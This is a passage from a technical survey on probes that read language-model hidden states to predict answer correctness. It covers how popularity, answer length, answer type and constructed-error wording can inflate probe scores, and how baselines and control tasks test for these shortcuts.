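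These experiments are good evidence that familiarity is a real internal state with effects on behaviour. They are poor evidence that the state tracks the truth of an answer, since a model made to treat a name as familiar answers whether or not it has any facts to offer. Some models also have the information and do not act on it. In three other model families that Brzezinka tested, a probe told real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but the largest model in each family did not refuse once in 1,600 answers. (A classifier that saw only the spelling of the names reached 0.79, so part of that score may come from how the invented names look.)

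Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that separates right answers from wrong ones among the questions the model answered. The best feature, measured before the answer began, had an AUROC of 0.73. The test set mixed famous and obscure subjects, so popularity may account for some of the feature's predictive power.

### Confident errors about popular subjects

A probe that detects familiarity can make serious mistakes, because familiarity doesn't always come with knowledge. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) examined what models say when they are wrong and how confident they are. They asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured popularity by sitelinks and counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the answer. They measured confidence as the average probability the model gave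 to the tokens of its answer.

Depending on the dataset, 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were more popular than the right ones. The pattern was strongest for basketball players' birthplaces, where the model kept giving the same large cities. The typical wrong birthplace had 186 sitelinks, and the typical right one had 75. For films, the typical wrong director was less popular than the right one, with 5 sitelinks compared with 21.

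For films and songs, models were more confident in a wrong answer if it often appeared in the same articles as the subject, with correlations from 0.14 to 0.66 after allowing for the popularity of the subject and the answer. The pattern was just as strong in larger versions of the same model. It did not appear for basketball players, probably because few articles mention both a player and a birthplace. The popularity of the subject itself correlated only weakly with confidence in wrong answers, at most 0.17.

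Ni and colleagues then tried to predict correctness from these numbers. A small network given only the model's confidence had an average AUROC of 0.840, and adding the count of shared articles raised it to 0.877. They stress that these correlations do not show that popularity causes overconfidence. Still, a probe that measures the strength of the link between subject and answer would probably rate these popular errors too highly.

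Cheang and colleagues found that errors driven by an association with the subject become more common as subjects become more famous. For example, a model may say that Obama was born in Chicago because so much text links him with the city. To identify these errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They counted a wrong answer as driven by an association if its prediction changed more than the average for correct answers. Such errors made up 1% of all responses about the least viewed subjects and 14% about the most viewed. Their share of all errors rose from about 1% to 29%. A familiarity probe catches errors about obscure subjects but misses errors driven by associations with famous ones.

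How much popularity helps also depends on the model. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), Giordano and Razniewski asked models to state everything they know about a subject instead of answering fixed questions. They sorted subjects into three groups by number of Wikidata statements and took 200 from each. The table gives precision, the share of a model's claims that a set of reference documents supported, and recall, the share of facts in those documents that the model mentioned.

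| Model | Measure | Under 20 statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

A claim by DeepSeek V3.2 is more likely to be right if its subject is popular. GPT-5.4's claims are slightly less likely to be right about popular subjects, and Llama 4 Scout shows almost no relationship. Part of GPT-5.4's drop may come from the reference documents, which probably omit more true facts about famous subjects. Another possible reason is that GPT-5.4 more often makes no claim when a subject is unfamiliar. Given 100 things that do not exist, it made claims about 22, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about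 91. A model that makes no claims about unfamiliar subjects avoids many of the errors that make popularity predictive. Researchers therefore have to fit the popularity baseline separately for each model and each way of asking.

### Is popularity a confounder or a cause of knowledge?

If a probe's score correlates with page views, its builders have to decide whether to control for popularity. The argument against doing so is that popularity increases what the model knows. A famous subject appears more often in the training text, so the model stores more facts about it and answers more questions about it correctly. The model's familiarity with the subject is one step in this process, and it is a property of that particular model.

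If a model had learned every fact about subjects with more than 1,000 page views a month and nothing about the rest, a probe that detects its stored knowledge would perfectly predict which answers are correct. But a researcher who compared only equally popular subjects would find all the answers right or all of them wrong, and so could not test whether the probe can tell right answers from wrong ones. It would be a mistake to conclude that the hidden states contain no information about correctness.

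Brzezinka has evidence that familiarity depends on the text a model was trained on. The evidence comes from probes trained to tell famous Polish names from invented ones. The correlation between the probes' scores and the real names' page views was 0.19 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.36 for a version of the same model with additional training on Polish text. The names and page views were the same in both cases.

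The first argument for removing popularity uses the same imaginary model. A table of page views would predict whether its answers are correct as perfectly as the probe does, so the probe's score alone is no evidence that anything inside the model matters. The second argument is that a model's familiarity with a subject does not distinguish a right fact from a wrong one. According to Cheang and colleagues, hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, which can happen whether or not the result is true.

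The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. For a subject e and a relation r, such as "birthplace", the model's success rate can be written as

s(e, r) = m + a(e) + b(r) + c(e, r),

where m is the overall average, a(e) is how much better or worse the model does on this subject, b(r) is how much easier or harder the relation is, and c(e, r) is what remains. If a model knows Napoleon's birthplace but not his military academy, and does not show the same gap for other people, that difference is in c. Popularity predicts part of a(e). KEEN estimates a(e) as a whole. Only c(e, r) concerns the model's knowledge of this particular fact.

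To test whether a probe detects more than popularity, researchers can group questions by relation and by the logarithm of page views, then score the probe within each group. A score clearly above the chance level of 0.5 means that the probe detects something page views don't capture. A score near 0.5 is harder to interpret, because controlling for popularity may also remove real differences in what the model knows.

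The evidence from such comparisons is limited. Brzezinka found that familiarity still helped to predict errors in both models tested after allowing for page views and the type of subject, but in one model only 7 of 240 real names had mostly correct answers. An earlier study, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026), covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Probes on four Polish models separated famous from invented names almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00. A further test held popularity roughly constant by using only the 42 famous athletes, and probes had to separate those a model described correctly from those it got wrong. AUROCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.93 in the comparisons with enough cases, while probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.67 to 0.82, because the best of many layers can score well by chance with only 42 names. Probes separated famous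 from invented names as well in the smallest model as in the largest, yet under the strictest grading the smallest model described none of the 42 athletes correctly, against 19 for the largest.

Researchers can test whether a probe distinguishes known facts from unknown ones by comparing two questions about the same subject, one that the model answered correctly and one that it got wrong. Popularity and familiarity are then the same for both questions, so a(e) cancels out. KEEN would score exactly 0.5 because it gives both questions the same number. A probe that reads the whole question can do better, but it may only have learned that models are right more often about birthplaces than about military academies, so it has to beat a baseline that uses only the relation. Any advantage over that baseline comes from c(e, r), the part that familiarity with the subject cannot explain.

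## What the answer text gives away: length, type and the wording of constructed errors

A post-answer probe can use all the shortcuts described so far, because the hidden states it reads are computed from the question as well as the answer. It can also use the answer's length, type and phrasing, any of which can correlate with correctness in a test set.

### Length

On short factual questions, wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measures how well length alone can identify wrong answers. The researchers had two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answer about 11,600 questions from three public collections, and GPT-4o mini graded each answer. They then compared simple length scores with published unsupervised methods for detecting wrong answers. Unlike trained probes, these methods compute a score by a fixed formula and use no labels.

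Perplexity measures how improbable the answer was under the model that produced it. Semantic entropy groups several sampled answers to one question by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. Eigenscore measures how much the hidden states vary across sampled answers, and eRank measures roughly how many independent directions the hidden states occupy. The table gives each method's correlation with answer length and its AUROC averaged over the three collections.

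| Score | Llama: correlation with length | Llama: AUROC | Mistral: correlation with length | Mistral: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Eigenscore | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| eRank | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Perplexity | 0.84 | 0.78 | −0.42 | 0.64 |
| Average length of several sampled answers | | 0.72 | | 0.71 |
| Length of one answer | | 0.67 | | 0.69 |

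Semantic entropy beats average length on both models, by 0.05 and 0.02. Eigenscore beats length by 0.03 on Llama but does worse on Mistral, even though it needs access to the model's hidden states and length needs only a word count. Length accounts for 68% of the variation in Eigenscore on Llama and 80% on Mistral. These correlations alone don't prove that Eigenscore detects only length, because the remaining variation could still contain something useful. But since Eigenscore does no better than length on Mistral, its performance there is not evidence that it detects anything else.

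Average answer length is computed over several sampled answers, so it is the right baseline for methods that also need several. A probe usually uses a single answer, so its fair baseline is the length of that answer, which has an AUROC of 0.67 on Llama and 0.69 on Mistral.

Some of the length signal may come from the marking, because the researchers counted refusals as wrong answers. A refusal is usually a whole sentence, while the right answer to a trivia question is often one or two words, so a length score can pick out refusals without detecting any false statement. Cutting off long answers at a token limit, as in the earlier mathematics example, also links wrong labels to length.

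### When the marking itself depends on length

Many researchers mark answers with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that other researchers designed for judging summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference answer. If that sequence has c words, the answer n words and the reference m words, the score is

F1 = 2c / (n + m),

and a common rule counts an answer as correct if the score is at least 0.3.

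If the answer contains the whole reference, then c = m and the score is 2m / (n + m), which drops below 0.3 once n is more than about 5.7 times m. With a two-word reference such as "Marie Curie", a right answer passes at 11 words and fails at 12. In the Mistral data, answers of more than 100 tokens always scored below 0.3, whether they were true or not.

The researchers demonstrated the problem by repeating sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds length but no information, and computing a detector's AUROC with ROUGE labels. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the AUROC rose from 0.85 without repetition to 0.94 with one repetition and 0.96 with four. It rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on TriviaQA and from 0.84 to 0.95 on SQuAD. This is probably because repetition pushes more of the longer correct answers below the 0.3 threshold, which makes the labels depend more on length and agree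 better with a detector that tracks length.

When GPT-4o mini replaced ROUGE as the marker, Eigenscore's AUROC for Mistral on Natural Questions fell from 0.87 to 0.67, and eRank's fell from 0.93 to 0.68. To test the two markers, three people judged each of 200 answers, many of them chosen because the markers disagreed. GPT-4o mini's agreement with the human verdicts was 0.72, and ROUGE's was 0.14. This sample makes ROUGE look worse than it would on typical answers, but GPT-4o mini is clearly the better marker.

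A trained probe is more likely than an unsupervised method to pick up marking errors that depend on answer length, because it learns from the labels. Its AUROC stays high on held-out data because those answers were marked by the same rule. Researchers can check the marking by reading a few dozen of the longest answers labelled wrong and of the shortest labelled right.

### Comparing answers of the same length

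A long answer can still be wrong for reasons that a probe detects properly. To find out how much of a probe's AUROC depends on length, researchers can sort the test answers by length, cut them into ten equal groups (deciles) and compare right and wrong answers only within a group. If group k contains R_k right answers and W_k wrong ones, and the probe's AUROC inside it is A_k, the combined score is

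A_within = Σ R_k W_k A_k / Σ R_k W_k.

Each group's weight is proportional to its number of pairs. A probe that detects only length will score close to 0.5 on this measure.

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) tested a probe on RAGTruth, a collection of nearly 18,000 responses that six language models wrote from source documents. The responses summarise news, answer questions or turn structured records into prose. Human annotators marked every passage that the source does not support, and a response counts as wrong if it contains any such passage. The probe is a logistic regression on hidden states from a middle layer, averaged over all tokens of the response. With hidden states from the largest model they used, its AUROC was 0.894.

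Length alone had an AUROC of 0.664 on the same 2,700 test responses. Within length deciles the probe's AUROC was 0.881, so length accounted for very little of its performance. These results differ from those for the unsupervised methods, which is a reason not to generalise about probes from either set.

Length had an AUROC of 0.712 for answers to questions, 0.515 for summaries and 0.482 for prose written from records. It was near chance in two of the three tasks, so part of the pooled 0.664 probably arises because the tasks differ in both typical answer length and error rate. Comparing only answers of similar length would remove some of the difference in length, but not all of it.

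The high AUROC is good evidence that something other than length separates supported from unsupported responses. But the probe's hidden states come from a model that reads the finished response and did not write it, so the result is not evidence about what the writing model's own states contain.

### Long reasoning

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so length and style can be more predictive of whether the answer is correct. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested probes on two Qwen3 models, with four and eight billion parameters. Each model had made 144,000 attempts at about 36,000 hard mathematics problems. The correctness probe, a small transformer that reads the hidden states of each step of an attempt, had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models.

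For comparison, the researchers trained a classifier on eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks, where the final answer appears, and the number and average length of the sentences. Its AUROC was 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The probe's AUROC was higher, by a margin too consistent to be chance but smaller than the 0.05 they had decided in advance to require. Adding the probe's score to the text classifier as an extra feature raised its AUROC by about 0.04 for both models, so the score contains some information that the text features don't.

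They also residualised the probe's score, removing the part that five variables predict: the attempt's length, the problem's difficulty and source collection, the final answer's length and whether that answer is a number. The AUROC fell to 0.73 and 0.72, still well above chance but with nearly a third of the margin above 0.5 gone. Some of what was removed may be genuine signal, since a struggling model may well write more.

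Length was a harder baseline to beat in their other task, finding the step at which a failed attempt became hopeless. They had the model continue each attempt several times from many points along it, and recorded how often it reached the right answer from each point. The hopeless step is the first one from which the success rate stays at or below 10%. A method scores a hit if the step it proposes is within two steps of the hopeless one.

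The baseline, which they call the length rule, ignores everything except the number of steps L. It always picks

t = round(f × (L − 1)),

where f is a single fraction fitted on other problems. If f is 0.75, the rule picks step 14 of a 20-step attempt. It works because the hopeless step usually comes late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger.

On 818 failed attempts by the smaller model, the length rule scored a hit 45% of the time. Two of the probes scored between 32% and 38% and fell below the rule in all 20 runs, even though one of them had trained on many of the same attempts. A probe trained directly to point at the hopeless step did better, scoring 46.3% against the rule's 46.9% on a larger set of 2,289 attempts, a difference small enough to be chance. Only an average of five such probes beat the rule, by 2.6 percentage points, but only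 with one of two ways of weighting the training examples.

These results concern where an attempt fails, so they do not contradict the correctness probe's 0.81 for predicting whether it fails. Because of a positioning error, the probe read the final step from a token in an earlier step in about half of the attempts. The target is also noisy, since 4 to 16 continuations give only a rough success rate. The hidden states may therefore encode where the error is even though these probes failed to find it. Still, any probe reported to find errors inside long reasoning must now at least beat a rule with one parameter.

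### Length as a symptom

One could object that length should not count as a shortcut, since it results from the model's difficulties. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests two ways this could happen. A model that has begun a false answer may add detail to keep it coherent, and an early mistake may lead to others, each taking more words.

Length raises an objection similar to the one about popularity, but it is a simpler case because anyone can count the words in an answer. If a probe's AUROC falls to chance among answers of equal length, the probe may still be detecting a real consequence of failure, but its users could count words instead. To support the claim that the hidden states contain more information than the text, a probe has to outperform a baseline that uses only length.

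### The type of answer

Answers differ in type as well as length, and success rates vary with type, as LLaMA-3-8B's results on Mintaka showed. A pre-answer probe has to infer the type from the question, but a post-answer probe can read it from the answer. The post-answer probe can also detect a mismatch between the two, such as a name in reply to "How many?". Such an answer is almost certainly wrong, and a reader can see that without the model's hidden states.

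Refusals are the extreme case, because under the usual marking rule none of them is right. Let r be the share of wrong answers that are refusals. A probe that detects refusals and nothing else ranks every right answer above those and ties on all other pairs, so

AUROC = r + (1 − r) / 2 = 0.5 + r / 2.

A probe that only detects refusals has an AUROC of 0.70 if 40% of the wrong answers are refusals, even though it can't distinguish false statements from true ones. Searching for "I don't know" and a few similar phrases would give the same result. Removing refusals from the test set and reporting their number separately is better.

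Marking errors can also concentrate in one type of answer. Subhnil and colleagues found that problems whose reference answer is "yes", "no" or a letter accounted for 47% of the smaller model's failed attempts. Some of those attempts were correct, but the marking program rejected "true" where the key had "yes", and it rejected some true-or-false answers because the key recorded them as letters. Correcting these labels changed the probe's AUROC by at most 0.004, but such errors could matter more in a small dataset where most wrong answers are of one type.

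The formula for length deciles also works for answer types. Researchers sort the answers into yes/no, numbers, dates, names, refusals and longer text, compute the AUROC within each type, and average the results, weighted by the number of pairs of right and wrong answers. Refusals drop out because a type without right answers has no such pairs. The report should give each type's AUROC and its number of right and wrong answers alongside the combined score, because the AUROC for a type with only ten wrong answers is unreliable.

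Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that task type alone predicted unsupported claims about as well as some detectors did. They tested the detectors on LLaMA-2 7B's responses in RAGTruth. The model made unsupported claims in 86% of the texts it wrote from records, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. A rule that flags every text written from records and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71. On the same data, Azaria and Mitchell's method had 0.70, and two versions of ReDeEP, which estimates how much a response relies on the source and how much on the model's memory, had 0.73 and 0.75.

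The next table gives AUROCs for three detectors on each task and on all three tasks combined. The figures for Azaria and Mitchell's method come from Dubanowska and colleagues' own run, which scored higher overall than the published 0.70.

| Detector | Answers to questions | Texts from records | Summaries | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's method | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
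| Logistic regression on hidden states | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Every detector scores higher on the whole collection than on any part of it. As in the worked example with 200 questions, the gain comes from recognising the group, which here is the task. The tasks are easy to tell apart because the record prompts are in JSON, a format full of brackets and field names. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a probe to detect JSON prompts from a single hidden state, and its AUROC was 1.0. Within tasks, the logistic regression still scores between 0.64 and 0.69, so it has some signal, but far less than one would infer from its score of 0.80 on the whole collection.

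### Wrong answers written to order

In the tests so far, the wrong answers were mistakes that a model made while trying to be right. Many datasets instead use false answers that a person or a language model was asked to write for each question. The probed model reads a question with a right or a false answer attached, without writing anything itself, and the probe classifies its hidden states. This set-up is called teacher forcing. It gives a balanced dataset with clean labels, but there is a risk that the deliberately false answers share patterns of wording that real mistakes lack.

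Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested 22 detection methods on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and three or four of them on eleven further models. They argue that four of the datasets contain artifacts of this kind. Their evidence is a baseline that has no access to any model and measures the similarity of two texts as the cosine between their TF-IDF word weights. On HaluEval, whose false answers came from ChatGPT, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.98.

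That figure needs care, because the baseline uses the answer key. Its formula is

s = cos(tfidf(false answer), tfidf(reference answer)),

so it scores a false answer by how much its words overlap with the right one. Someone using a detector on a live system has no reference answer, and if they had one they would not need a detector. A probe reading a question and a single answer cannot carry out this comparison either. The 0.98 therefore shows that the two kinds of answer differ in their words. It does not show that a reader without the key could tell which is which.

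The formula also doesn't specify how the baseline handles a right answer. If it compared each right answer with itself, the similarity would be exactly 1 and the baseline would be nearly perfect on every dataset, but its AUROC on two of the other datasets is about 0.7. The table compares the baseline with two probes on Llama-3.3-70B. One is DRIFT, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, which uses the differences between four upper layers, averaged over the answer's tokens. The other is a version of Azaria and Mitchell's method that uses the last token at one layer.

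| Dataset | Word overlap with the key | DRIFT | Last-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Legal questions | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| MedHallu (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| HaluBench (several fields) | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

If the probes picked up on word overlap, they should do well wherever the baseline does. This happens only on HaluEval, and only with DRIFT. On the legal questions the baseline scores 0.89 and both probes are near chance, as one would expect if the baseline's advantage comes from having the answer key. The table therefore gives weaker support than Hussain and Kantarcioglu claim for their view that artifacts explain much of the field's progress. Some figures are also unstable. DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu is 0.55 in the main results and 0.89 in a later check of the high scores.

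Better evidence comes from rerunning DRIFT on HaluEval with answers that the model wrote freely, which lowered the AUROC from 0.96 to 0.62. The new answers differed in who made the errors and how subtle they were, as well as in wording, so wording may not account for the whole drop of 0.34. Whatever caused the drop, 0.62 is the relevant figure for catching a model's own mistakes.

On HaluBench, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu classify as freely generated, both probes kept an AUROC of 0.91, and DRIFT averaged 0.88 over twelve models. The 0.91 is the strongest result for probes in the study and is 0.14 above the word-overlap baseline. But the baseline's AUROC of 0.77 indicates that HaluBench still contains wording cues. Among the other datasets, a DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval also did best on HaluBench, with an AUROC of 0.73, so the two datasets may share some cues.

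### Taking away the question and the source

Magata and Shimomura measured what the wording gives away more directly in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, which tests probes meant to check whether an answer agrees with a source document. They gave the model the answer alone, then the question and answer, then the question, source and answer, and trained the same kind of probe on the hidden states in each case. A probe that compares the answer with the source should fail when the source is missing.

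On PHANTOM, a set of questions about long financial documents, the probe with everything in view had an AUPRC of 0.97. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, and a probe that guesses gets a score equal to the share of positive cases, not 0.5. Magata and Shimomura therefore report the part above that baseline:

share from the answer alone = (AUPRC with answer only − baseline) / (AUPRC with everything − baseline).

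The answer alone accounted for 80.6% of the probe's improvement over the baseline. If half of the cases were positive, for instance, the baseline would be 0.5 and the answer alone would give about 0.88. The question and the source together supplied the remaining fifth of the improvement, so the probe did not rely only on wording, but its score of 0.97 was weak evidence that it checked the source.

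Two further datasets show that how well a probe does from the answer alone depends on who wrote the false answers. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was given the question, the source and the right answer and asked to write a false one, a probe given only the answer did nearly as well as one given the full input. On TruthfulQA, where people wrote short true and false answers, the answer alone was a much weaker cue, and adding the question brought modest but consistent gains. Magata and Shimomura also ran controls in which they shuffled the labels and replaced the answers with hashed versions. The results indicate that the signal came from the natural wording of the answers and not from a leak in the processing.

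An answer-only score can reflect a kind of knowledge as well as style. A model reading "The company's revenue fell to minus four dollars" may represent the sentence as implausible without having seen a source. The audit can't separate this knowledge from a habit of phrasing, or from the tendency of a probe trained on fabricated errors to detect unlikely text. It can rule out the claim that the whole score comes from checking the answer against the document.

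The audit needs no new data, only two more passes of the model over the same answers, so it is easy to run on any dataset with constructed errors. If a probe does nearly as well on the answer alone as on the full input, the remedy is to replace the constructed errors with mistakes the model makes by itself. Researchers can sample several answers per question from the model they are probing, mark them, and train and test on the mistakes.

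### Two opposite results on RAGTruth

RAGTruth contains real mistakes, so the wording of constructed errors cannot be the problem there, but two teams report conflicting results on it. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report scores of 0.47 for DRIFT and 0.46 for the last-token probe. They call RAGTruth an unsolved benchmark on which every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57, but their own table lists 0.78 for a method that measures how much activations vary over ten sampled responses. Rathmayr and colleagues' probe scored 0.894.

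The size of the training set is the most obvious difference. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 responses, 400 for training and 100 for testing, and DRIFT fits one weight to each of 49,164 numbers. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 responses and compressed each hidden state to 512 numbers. Without the compression, and with the default settings, their AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.85. When they compared layers using 5,000 training responses, the best layers gave 0.73 to 0.80. The trend suggests that 400 responses are too few for a probe of this kind. Bad luck in the test set is a less likely explanation, because a probe with a true AUROC near 0.86 would be very unlikely to score 0.47 on 100 test responses. A probe that had learned nothing would typically score within about 0.06 of 0.5.

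Mismatched labels may also matter. RAGTruth's annotators judged responses that six models wrote in 2023. Llama-3.3-70B was not one of them, so the labels apply to its hidden states only if it reads those responses. If it writes new ones, the labels no longer describe them, and any probe will be at chance. A team that gets 0.47 on RAGTruth should check for this mismatch before drawing conclusions about hidden states.

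A different weakness of the 0.894 is that it pools groups with very different error rates. The three tasks in the test set had unsupported content in about 64%, 23% and 18% of responses, so knowing only the task would give an AUROC of about 0.73. The rate for the six writing models ranged from 9% for GPT-4 to 56% for Mistral-7B, so knowing only the writer would give about 0.72, and a language model's style can make it recognisable. Rathmayr and colleagues point out this problem and report averages within groups. The probe's AUROC was 0.859 averaged over tasks and 0.857 averaged over writers, but each average removes only one of the two cues.

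So the evidence favours a real signal on RAGTruth, with an AUROC nearer 0.86 than 0.89, and perhaps lower for responses from one model on one task. Dubanowska and colleagues come closest to testing that case. Their logistic regression on LLaMA-2 7B's hidden states for its own responses scored 0.64 to 0.69 within tasks.

How well the signal transfers to other data is less certain. Dubanowska and colleagues' detectors were close to chance on SQuAD after training on RAGTruth. Without further training, Rathmayr and colleagues' probes scored 0.64 to 0.70 on HaluEval's summaries, 0.68 to 0.80 on its dialogues and 0.84 to 0.94 on its question answering. The question-answering scores may not be strong evidence of transfer, because HaluEval's false answers are constructed and, according to *The Illusion of Progress*, longer than the true ones. Length also predicts errors in RAGTruth, and does so best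 in question answering. Scoring the transferred probe within length deciles on HaluEval would show how well it does on question answering when the answers are of similar length.

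## Building baselines that never see the model

Each check so far looks for a known shortcut, and Seo and colleagues expect that others remain undiscovered. A baseline predictor doesn't need a list of shortcuts. Researchers train it on the same labels as the probe but give it only the text, or facts about the text, instead of the answering model's hidden states. If it predicts correctness as well as the probe, the probe's score alone is no evidence that the hidden states contain information that the text does not.

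### Choosing the inputs

The input can be one number per question or everything that a language model can extract from the text.

| Input | Used by | What the baseline can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata, such as topic, question type or page views | Anyone whose dataset has tags | The shortcut that the tag describes |
| Counts of characters, words, digits, commas and capitalised words, and any year mentioned | Kazei | Length, format and dates |
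| Word weights (TF-IDF) | Lugoloobi and colleagues, Kazei | Topic and phrasing |
| Sentence embedding | Seo and colleagues, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Topic, type and meaning, perhaps some facts |
| Fine-tuned language model | Kirin | Whatever a reader of that ability could notice |

A sentence embedding is a vector that a network computes for a whole text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.

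Running several of these baselines is worthwhile. A metadata-only baseline is weak, but if it does well, the researcher knows which shortcut to remove. A fine-tuned model is much stronger, but its success shows only that the text contains some cue.

For a post-answer probe, the baseline has to use the same part of the answer as the probe. Kirin probed a small reasoning model on logic questions, using the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning. It included only answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. The probe's AUROC was 0.758. A language model fine-tuned to predict correctness from the same tokens did about as well, so the text also contained much of what the probe detected.

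The probabilities that a model assigns to its own tokens come from the model, so researchers should report baselines that include them separately from text-only baselines. These baselines test whether the hidden states add any information about correctness beyond the model's outputs.

### Training on equal terms

The baseline needs the same labels, data split and amount of tuning as the probe. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried every layer for their probes, several tokens at the end of the prompt, and eight strengths of regularisation (a penalty on large weights). They tried the same eight strengths for their baselines, which used word weights and word count. They made every choice on validation questions and scored the test questions once, so the longer search for the probe could not inflate its test score.

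Kazei chose the probe's layer on the test data and found, in a rerun with shuffled labels, that a probe can beat the baseline by about one percentage point without any signal. The questions came from 21 template files, so near-copies, such as questions about who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in different years, could end up in both the training and the test data. Any overlap probably helped the baselines at least as much as the probe, but splitting by template would remove the doubt.

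### Adding hidden states to the baseline

There are two ways to compare a probe with a baseline. One is to train them separately and subtract the scores. The other is to train one predictor on the baseline's inputs alone and a second on those inputs plus the hidden states. *Conditional probing* (2021) sets out the difference formally. Let B be the baseline's inputs, H the hidden states and Y the label, and let E(·) be the prediction error (cross-entropy) of the best predictor of a given type. Then

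separate comparison = E(B) − E(H)

joint comparison = E(B) − E(B and H).

In the joint comparison, both predictors receive B, so the comparison measures only what the hidden states H add to it. To keep the two predictors the same size, the one without H receives a vector of zeros in its place.

In Kirin's results on GSM8K, with 170 questions and four solutions to each, a baseline that used solution length and the model's confidence in its tokens had an AUROC of 0.731, and a probe on the hidden states had 0.745. A predictor with both sets of inputs reached 0.797, which is 0.066 above the baseline, so the hidden states contained information that length and confidence did not. Comparing the probe with the baseline understates this contribution, because their scores differ by only 0.014.

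These numbers are more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence of self-knowledge. Besides the mislabelled answers described earlier, Kirin found that the probe's input text ended where the reference answer first appeared. Because the reference answer also determined the label, the label could affect what the probe read.

An increase like this should be reported with a confidence interval. To compute one, researchers draw questions at random with replacement until they have as many as in the test set, keep every answer to each question drawn, and calculate both AUROCs and their difference. They repeat this at least a thousand times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences. They should draw questions rather than single answers because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, and treating them as independent makes the interval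 too narrow. The interval for Kirin's increase of 0.066 was 0.021 to 0.112.

Small test sets give wide intervals. On 170 logic questions, the hidden states added 0.141 to the same kind of baseline. The held-out data contained only about 19 wrong answers, and the interval ran from 0.004 to 0.290. With 680 questions, the increase was 0.111 and the interval ran from 0.056 to 0.169.

The result can also depend on one or two baseline features. On 599 new logic questions, the hidden states added 0.095 over the baseline. Kirin then added prompt length and the number of proof steps to the baseline, both of which can be worked out from the question, and the gain fell to 0.032, with an interval from −0.031 to 0.098. The same change made almost no difference on the earlier 680 questions, which is a reason to repeat the comparison on fresh data.

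### Control tasks test for memorisation

Researchers often validate probes with control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A control task tests something different from a baseline.

Hewitt and Liang studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For a control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it kept wherever it appeared. ELMo could not represent these random tags, so a probe could learn them only by memorising which word had which tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

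A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so its high accuracy was weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised the selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

The obvious equivalent for a correctness probe, giving each question a random label, would not catch a probe that relied entirely on a shortcut. Memorising a random label helps only if the same question appears in the test data, and a proper split keeps test questions out of training. Every probe would therefore score about 0.5 on the control. In the earlier example with 200 questions, the probe that detected only yes/no questions would score 0.75 on the real labels and 0.5 on the random ones, so it would pass with a selectivity of 0.25.

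*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks on the grounds that the best solver of such a task is "a pure memorizer" and that the task may look nothing like natural language.

A control task can test for a shortcut if its random labels depend only on that shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by detecting position. A second control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this second control, by an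 average AUROC margin of 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

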